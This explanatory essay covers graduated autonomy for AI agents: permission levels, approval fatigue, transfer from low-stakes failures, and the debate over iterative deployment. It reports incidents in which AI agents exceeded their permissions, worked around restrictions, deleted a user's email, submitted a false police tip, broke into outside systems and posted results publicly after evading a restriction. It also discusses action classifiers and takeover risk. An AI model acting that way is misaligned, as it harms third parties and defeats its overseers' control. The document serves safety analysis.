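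Utah could easily add a numerical rule for when to require physician approval again. Suppose it considered a 1% rate of serious errors acceptable and a 5% rate unacceptable. It could bring back physician approval whenever reviewers found at least four serious errors among 100 patients. An AI with a 5% error rate would trigger the rule in about 74% of groups of 100, while one with a 1% rate would do so in about 2%. The rule would work only while physicians reviewed every prescription. If they reviewed only 5%, they would need 2,000 prescriptions to collect 100 reviews, and an AI with a 5% error rate would have made about 100 serious errors by then.

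## What should earn an AI agent more autonomy?

Utah's pilots loosen the limits on one kind of decision. The stages are less obvious for a coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, because it may read files, run tests, change shared code and delete data within the same hour. Setting a separate permission for each kind of action works better than giving the whole agent one autonomy level, because thousands of harmless actions are poor evidence of how the agent will handle a rare destructive one.

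### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's level of autonomy by the user's role.

1. As an operator, the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a page.
2. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
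4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every action, or let a simple one run all day unattended.

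SAE International, a standards body, defines the levels for cars by who does the driving. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself, but the driver must take over on request, as under Regulation 157. At level 4, the car drives itself without needing anyone to take over, but only within set conditions, as with Waymo's robotaxis. Because every car does the same job, a regulator can roughly tell from its level what could go wrong. That isn't possible with an agent's level, since an approver might be supervising anything from a holiday booking to a payroll.

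Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then add more and more help until it completed enough of its tasks. This test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on capability. It doesn't measure harm, so an agent could pass while deleting files it should have left alone.

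### Tying levels to evidence

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) proposes a set of levels for coding agents, with a different condition for each level. Soei is a design for a system that records what agents do and compares it with what they report.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does | Evidence required first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Suggest code | Applies every change | None |
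| 1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approves changes | A record of which edits took effect, and a report on how often the agent hands back unchecked work |
| 2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Reviews unchecked or disputed work | A check or a warning flag for every claim of finished work, few unchecked hand-backs, and no leaked passwords |
| 3 | Run several sessions and helper agents that build on one another | Audits samples | A trace of every file that passes between sessions, and checks behind at least 95% of claims of finished work |
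| 4 | Merge and release code within a set policy | Sets the policy and reviews audits | Signed records of each file's origin, tests against known right answers, and automatic demotion |

An agent would earn a level of autonomy for one class of task at a time. It would lose that level automatically if any measure crossed its threshold, either in real use or when the agent repeated old tasks. Switching to a newer model might cause this, for example, by increasing the share of work the agent hands back unchecked.

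For this proposal, Khan and Kumar have built a prototype of the recorder but nothing that enforces the levels, and they haven't tested whether agents promoted this way do less harm. Their data come from 45 sessions by a single developer, in which the agent marked 322 tasks as complete after editing code but had run a check on only 136 of them (42%, against a target of 95%).

The prototype also records only that a check ran, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and Kumar list fixing this as their first improvement. Until they do, an agent could earn promotion by running a trivial check after every edit, and training that rewarded promotion would encourage this, just as it can encourage inflated confidence.

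The 95% target is practical to test for common tasks. If an agent has checked its work on 59 tasks in a row, its operator can be 95% confident that it checks its work at least 95% of the time. The developer's agent completed 322 tasks in about five months, but it would take far too long to record 59 instances of a rare action.

### One permission per action

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the engineer Osmani (2026) suggests asking what level of autonomy a task deserves and "what verification makes that level defensible". The answer depends largely on how serious a mistake would be.

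Suppose a team accepts an expected loss of $5 per action. A bad edit in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, wastes at most $5 of someone's time, so the agent may edit there even if it is always wrong. A bad merge into the team's shared code costs $500, so the agent may be wrong at most 1% of the time. Losing the customer database costs $1 million, so the agent may be wrong at most once in 200,000 deletions. By the rule of three, about 300 merges without an error would justify letting the agent merge, but letting it delete databases would require about 600,000 deletions without an error, a record no agent is likely to have.

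A single score for the whole agent hides these differences. If an agent has read or edited files 9,990 times without a problem and made ten merges, two of which broke something, its overall success rate is 99.98%, but a fifth of its merges failed.

| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Confidence needed | Permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | The file stays the same, but nobody can take back a leaked secret | None, unless the agent can also send data out | Low | Allow, but keep passwords out of reach |
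| Edit in a sandbox | Full: the team can discard the copy | None outside the sandbox | None | Allow |
| Merge into shared code | Usually good, except for harm done before someone notices | Colleagues, and customers if merged code goes live automatically | Moderate: passed tests and a good record on similar merges | Allow for kinds of change with a good record, otherwise ask |
| Delete a database | None without a backup | Everyone who relies on the data | Higher than any record could support | Leave it to a person |

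Reading files is riskier than it looks. Khan and Kumar found text resembling passwords or access keys in the logs of 16 of the 45 sessions. For the database, reducing the loss is much easier than collecting the evidence. If "delete" only hid the data for 30 days, a mistake might cost $500 in disruption, and the agent would need no better record than it does for a merge.

The same command can also belong in different rows, because sending code to the team's private store is routine but sending it to a public website is a leak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that examines each action the company's coding agent takes in auto mode and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped the agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing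 site after it had failed to upload the report to an internal drive.

Auto mode also has a simple form of automatic demotion. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This rule responds to blocked actions within a single session, whereas Soei would demote an agent for poor results over many tasks.

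### How users grant autonomy

CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces the main findings of an Anthropic study from early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, though this may apply only to the most complex tasks.

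Anthropic described the change as a "steady accumulation of trust", in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company added that the default setting required approval for every action, so some users may have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

The rise in interruptions could mean that experienced users watch the agent's work and step in when it matters, or that more of them have switched approvals off and can stop a bad step only by interrupting. In the second case, interruptions could rise even if users were paying less attention. The groups may also differ in more than experience, since people who had very bad results with the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

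The agent's longest stretches of work almost doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The smooth increase also suggests that users didn't reassess the agent each time the model changed, though they should have if their trust rested on the old model's record.

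Even a user who relied strictly on the evidence would have little of it about the worst errors. After 750 sessions without a disaster, the true rate could still be one in 250 sessions. For someone who runs five sessions a day, that rate would mean one disaster every ten working weeks.

Since then, Anthropic has probably changed users' habits more than their own experience has. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic based the decision on tests of the classifier, so a new user's agent starts with this autonomy before the user has seen any evidence that it is warranted.

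### Approval fatigue

Asking people to approve every action had largely stopped working as a safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people repeatedly asked for approval stop paying close attention to the requests. Users were approving 93% of requests in March 2026 and 97% by August. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they will refuse when a question gets their attention.

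Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Each session included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands by about half a percentage point.

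The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose real database was at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used clearly dangerous commands. The classifier may do much worse on ambiguous ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. It missed many of them because the agent made the change by editing a file.

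Fatigue can turn an approver into an observer even if nobody changes the agent's autonomy level. A person who catches 5% of dangerous commands provides hardly any protection. Users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off, which removes even that protection.

A user who approves everything also makes the operating record unreliable. If the developer counted each approval as a success, the agent would appear to be perfect. Giving an agent more autonomy should therefore depend on outcomes that someone has checked, such as whether a merge later had to be undone.

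Asking less often would help, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. It is safer not to give the agent any access to the most damaging actions.

People also defer to agents on questions that deserve thought. In a randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, although the researchers had picked that option at random. An agent that consults its user at every important choice may therefore still be making most of the choices.

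### Harm from low-stakes work

Granting permission action by action works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are low-stakes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October's review in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

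Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a police website, had a form asking for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted an invented tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police filter marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police's reminder that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

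The effects of filling in a form on a random page depend on who receives the form, even if the task looks trivial. The instructions listed forbidden actions, so they covered only the dangers their author had thought of. Software that blocked the model from sending any data would have prevented the false tip even if nobody had thought of police forms.

A written instruction is a weak limit on an agent, even when it covers the right action. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and then wait for her approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction seems to have dropped out of the model's working memory. The agent began deleting her email, and she had to run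 to her computer to stop it. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

Technical barriers can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Engineers could have found the error by trying to open an outside website from the test system before starting the model.

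Anthropic found three of these incidents through a search of about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. For those seven months, the operating record was missing a serious failure, so anyone deciding whether to give the model more autonomy would have seen a better record than it deserved.

After the cases on real websites, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those of models that had done nothing wrong. It will restore access once it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Access therefore depends on Anthropic's ability to detect misbehavior, and a model can't regain it just by behaving well for a while.

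## Do cheap failures teach a system to avoid expensive ones?

Anyone who lifts a limit on a learning system is relying on evidence gathered while the limit was in place. That evidence is useful only if the failures under the limit resemble the ones that could happen without it. Robots that practise by crashing can learn to avoid obstacles in buildings they have never seen. It is less clear that lessons from small failures carry over to higher speeds, more serious accidents or more capable systems.

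### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

Kahn and colleagues tried to keep their robots' crashes slow and few. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, made a drone crash on purpose, as often as possible. Human pilots rarely fly into obstacles they could avoid, so recordings of their flights contain almost no examples of what not to do. The drone was a hobby model with a protective hull around its rotors, and the hull was cheap to replace. The method worked as follows:

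1. The drone takes off, picks a random direction and flies straight until it hits something.
2. Its accelerometer marks the moment of impact. The drone returns to its starting point and picks another direction, and continues until it has a crash it can't recover from.
3. Software labels the images from the start of each flight "safe to go straight" and those from just before the impact "unsafe". It ignores the ones in between.
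4. A neural network that can already recognise objects in photographs learns to tell the two groups apart.
5. The researchers let the network fly the drone, which now crashes only where the network is wrong, and add those harder examples to the data.

The drone crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor places over about 40 hours of flying, or about once every 12 or 13 seconds. It steered by running the network on the left part, the right part and the whole of the camera image. If the whole image looked safe enough, it flew forward while turning towards the safer side. Otherwise it stopped and turned until the way ahead looked clear.

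Gandhi and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. One flew in a straight line in the best possible direction. Another steered by a network trained on about 220,000 indoor examples to estimate distances from a single image. The third was a person with a joystick who saw only the drone's camera view. Each made five flights in each place, and the table gives the average distance in metres before a collision.

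| Place | Straight line | Estimated distances | Trained on crashes | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (in the training data) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Entrance hall (in the training data) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| The same hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
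| Corridors with right-angled turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The drone trained on crashes flew roughly two to nine times as far as the one that estimated distances. In the hallway, it also flew further than human pilots did. Its advantage was largest near glass doors, which make distances hard to estimate. It had flown into glass during training, so it may have learned what glass looks like just before an impact.

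Four of the six places were new to the drone, so what it learned carried over to other buildings. But it averaged only about 0.5 m/s in all six, and the researchers didn't test whether it could avoid obstacles at higher speeds. The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from the crashes, because the distance network was trained on a different task with different images.

Later work got more information out of each crash. *Collision Replay* (2021) describes a network that predicts how many steps away a collision is, rather than only whether it is near. This also made it slightly better than the older method at recognising nearby collisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 compared with 0.85 for collisions within two steps, and 0.66 compared with 0.62 for collisions within eight steps. Both methods were much worse at the longer range, which a faster robot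 needs.

In 2020, Kahn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine trained a wheeled robot on its own outdoor collisions and bumpy rides. It learned to drive through tall grass, which a laser scanner would register as an obstacle. *FPV-CRASH* (2026), a more recent crash dataset, is for locating the moment of impact in video from a drone's camera, which could help when there is no accelerometer record.

### When speed changes the problem

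Practice at low speed can teach a robot to brake too late. Braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the robot travels *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. Doubling the speed quadruples this braking distance but only doubles the distance the robot covers before the brakes take effect.

Suppose a robot takes a quarter of a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². At 1 m/s it travels 0.25 metres while reacting and another 0.25 metres while braking, so practice at that speed teaches it to respond half a metre from a wall. At 2 m/s it would need 1.5 metres to stop. If it still responded at half a metre, it would reach the wall before it began to brake and hit it at full speed.

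Engineers can correct for this because they know the formula. It is harder to prepare for something that doesn't happen below a certain speed. Suppose a car's tyres can provide up to 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and the car is going around a bend with a radius of 5 metres. The bend requires *v*²/5, which is 3.2 m/s² at 4 m/s and 7.2 m/s² at 6 m/s. The car would skid at 6 m/s, but not in a thousand laps at 4 m/s.

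Raising the speed limit in small steps, as Stachowicz and Levine did, makes it likely that the first skid happens just above 5 m/s, where it is mild. This works when harm grows gradually with speed. If there is a cliff beside the bend, the first skid may be as bad as any later one.

### Heinrich's ratio

Safety engineers have argued for decades over whether minor accidents help predict serious ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

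The safety engineer Fred Manuele later pointed out that Heinrich's original records are unavailable, so nobody can check the ratio. Even a correct ratio wouldn't show that minor and major injuries have the same causes. Suppose a factory has 1,000 falls a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and two gas leaks a year, each with a 20% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year from falls and 0.4 from leaks. Halving the falls would cut accidents by about half but expected deaths by only 10%.

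In April 2010, managers visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. The same day, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The crew's good record of avoiding accidents such as slips and falls was little evidence about the pressure in the well.

Near misses are more informative when they have the same cause as the accident people want to prevent. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested the idea more widely in 2004 with incidents on British railways. Of 21 types of cause,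 only three appeared in significantly different proportions among near misses, incidents with damage, and incidents with injuries or deaths. This supports learning from near misses, at least on railways, though the study may have had too few cases to detect other differences.

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't, apparently because they mistook good luck for evidence of safety. A learning system could make the same mistake if its training data contains only outcomes. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and someone restores it from a backup, the deletion should still be labeled as an error in the training data, because the next folder may have no backup.

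### Hazards that come with scale or ability

Some failures happen only when many copies of a system run at once. Suppose a shopping agent orders extra rice whenever a shop's stock looks low. One agent does no harm, but 100,000 copies could empty the shops in an afternoon, because each would respond to the shortage by ordering more. A trial with 50 users would not reveal this problem.

Other failures appear only once a system is capable enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. When earlier models hit a technical restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and in one case it spent an hour finding a way around a restriction and then posted its results on a public website. The earlier models had no failures of this kind on record because they had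 stopped at the restrictions.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problem, but limited, monitored internal use exposed it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When it recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the first several weeks.

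### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could learn little from weaker systems and could only practise being careful, which is how OpenAI explains its initial decision to withhold its GPT-2 model in 2019. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. Releasing each one shows developers how it fails and how people misuse it, and gives society time to adapt before the next.

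OpenAI qualifies this argument. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might restrict such a model to trusted users, or release only tools the model has produced. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, still accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that in the post OpenAI leans towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, so it was already combining caution with learning from use.

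Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the opposing case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so developers would have no second attempt. Developers would have learned only from systems that lacked this ability, and applying those lessons to a system that has it would depend on an untested theory of how AI changes as it becomes more capable.

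In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares this to the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could have tested the engine many times without seeing this failure if no test included 11 months in space.

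Joe Carlsmith replies in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They manage it by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Two months before the landing, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 km of the Moon's surface and returned. Developers might likewise learn from catching a weaker AI attempting to take control.

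Yudkowsky and Carlsmith disagree about how similar the practice can be to the real attempt. Neither disputes that experiments teach developers something or that a failure could be final. In its review, Lawfare considers the book's central claim unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

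A distinction drawn by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano shows where the two sides disagree. He calls a setting low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behaviour over a long period is important. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a week, each of which can lose at most $1, and its developers need a week to notice a fault and retrain it. A fault then costs them at most $1,000. Their main task is to find a training objective that rewards the right behaviour, because they can correct mistakes before the losses add up. If a single decision could bankrupt them, a good objective wouldn't be enough, because retraining would come too late. The agent would also have to behave well in situations it had never met.

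Christiano expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error before the stakes become that high. He thinks the high-stakes problem needs its own methods for making a system reliable, even if the system succeeds in low-stakes settings. Yudkowsky thinks that methods developed on weaker systems will transfer poorly to a superhuman one, so good results in low-stakes settings reassure him much less. A system that can tell when the stakes are low may also behave well only then.

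### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The same problem arises when a company judges whether its current models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic gives its experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe, undetected misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. It also lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

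METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

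The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding when those capabilities grow. Suppose evaluators can't rule out a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, but are sure that any attempt would have only a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The risk is then 0.01%. If the next model is no better aligned but would succeed 20% of the time, the risk is 2%, which is 200 times as high.

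The first model's record would hardly help. If nobody notices failed attempts, a record without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether or not the model would attempt one, so it lowers the 10% only to about 9.99%. If evaluators can detect failed attempts, they can learn much more from the record. Anthropic made a similar check after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many from tests and training, and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. This is useful evidence about those models if the search would have recognised an attempt.

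METR had accepted a similar argument a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By November 2026 the argument was harder to support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

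In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

### What would favour each side?

OpenAI's view would gain support if new kinds of failure kept appearing first in a mild form and fixes developed on one model kept working on the next. Severe failures that appeared without milder ones first, or safeguards that suddenly stopped working after several generations of models, would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

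Developers could test this by applying one model's safeguards, unchanged, to its successor before designing new ones. If the safeguards stopped 90% of unwanted actions in one generation, 85% in the next and 80% in the one after, developers could predict the decline. A drop from 90% to 20% would be much more worrying, because developers could not have predicted it from the earlier results.

The failures of 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's behaviour while access was limited, and reports that better results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. But the behaviour was new, and the result doesn't show that the fixes will work on a more capable model. In a follow-up to the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point to AI agents that got onto the internet without permission and later broke into other companies' systems.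 Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, note that AI safety researchers have largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment, and offer a reading between theirs and that of cybersecurity specialists. Better isolation should help with the next model too if the main cause was poor isolation of the test systems, but it may not hold for long if the cause was that more capable agents are better at finding ways out.

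Good test results are also ambiguous. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. Results from real use, and from tests that developers kept out of training, would therefore be better evidence that a fix had carried over to new situations.

Even then, successes would settle the dispute slowly, because both sides expect many fixes to work on systems too weak to cause a final disaster. Suppose OpenAI's view implies a 95% chance that safeguards carry over to the next generation, and the opposing view implies 90%. Ten successes in a row would multiply the odds in favour of OpenAI's view by only about 1.7, while a single failure would halve them.
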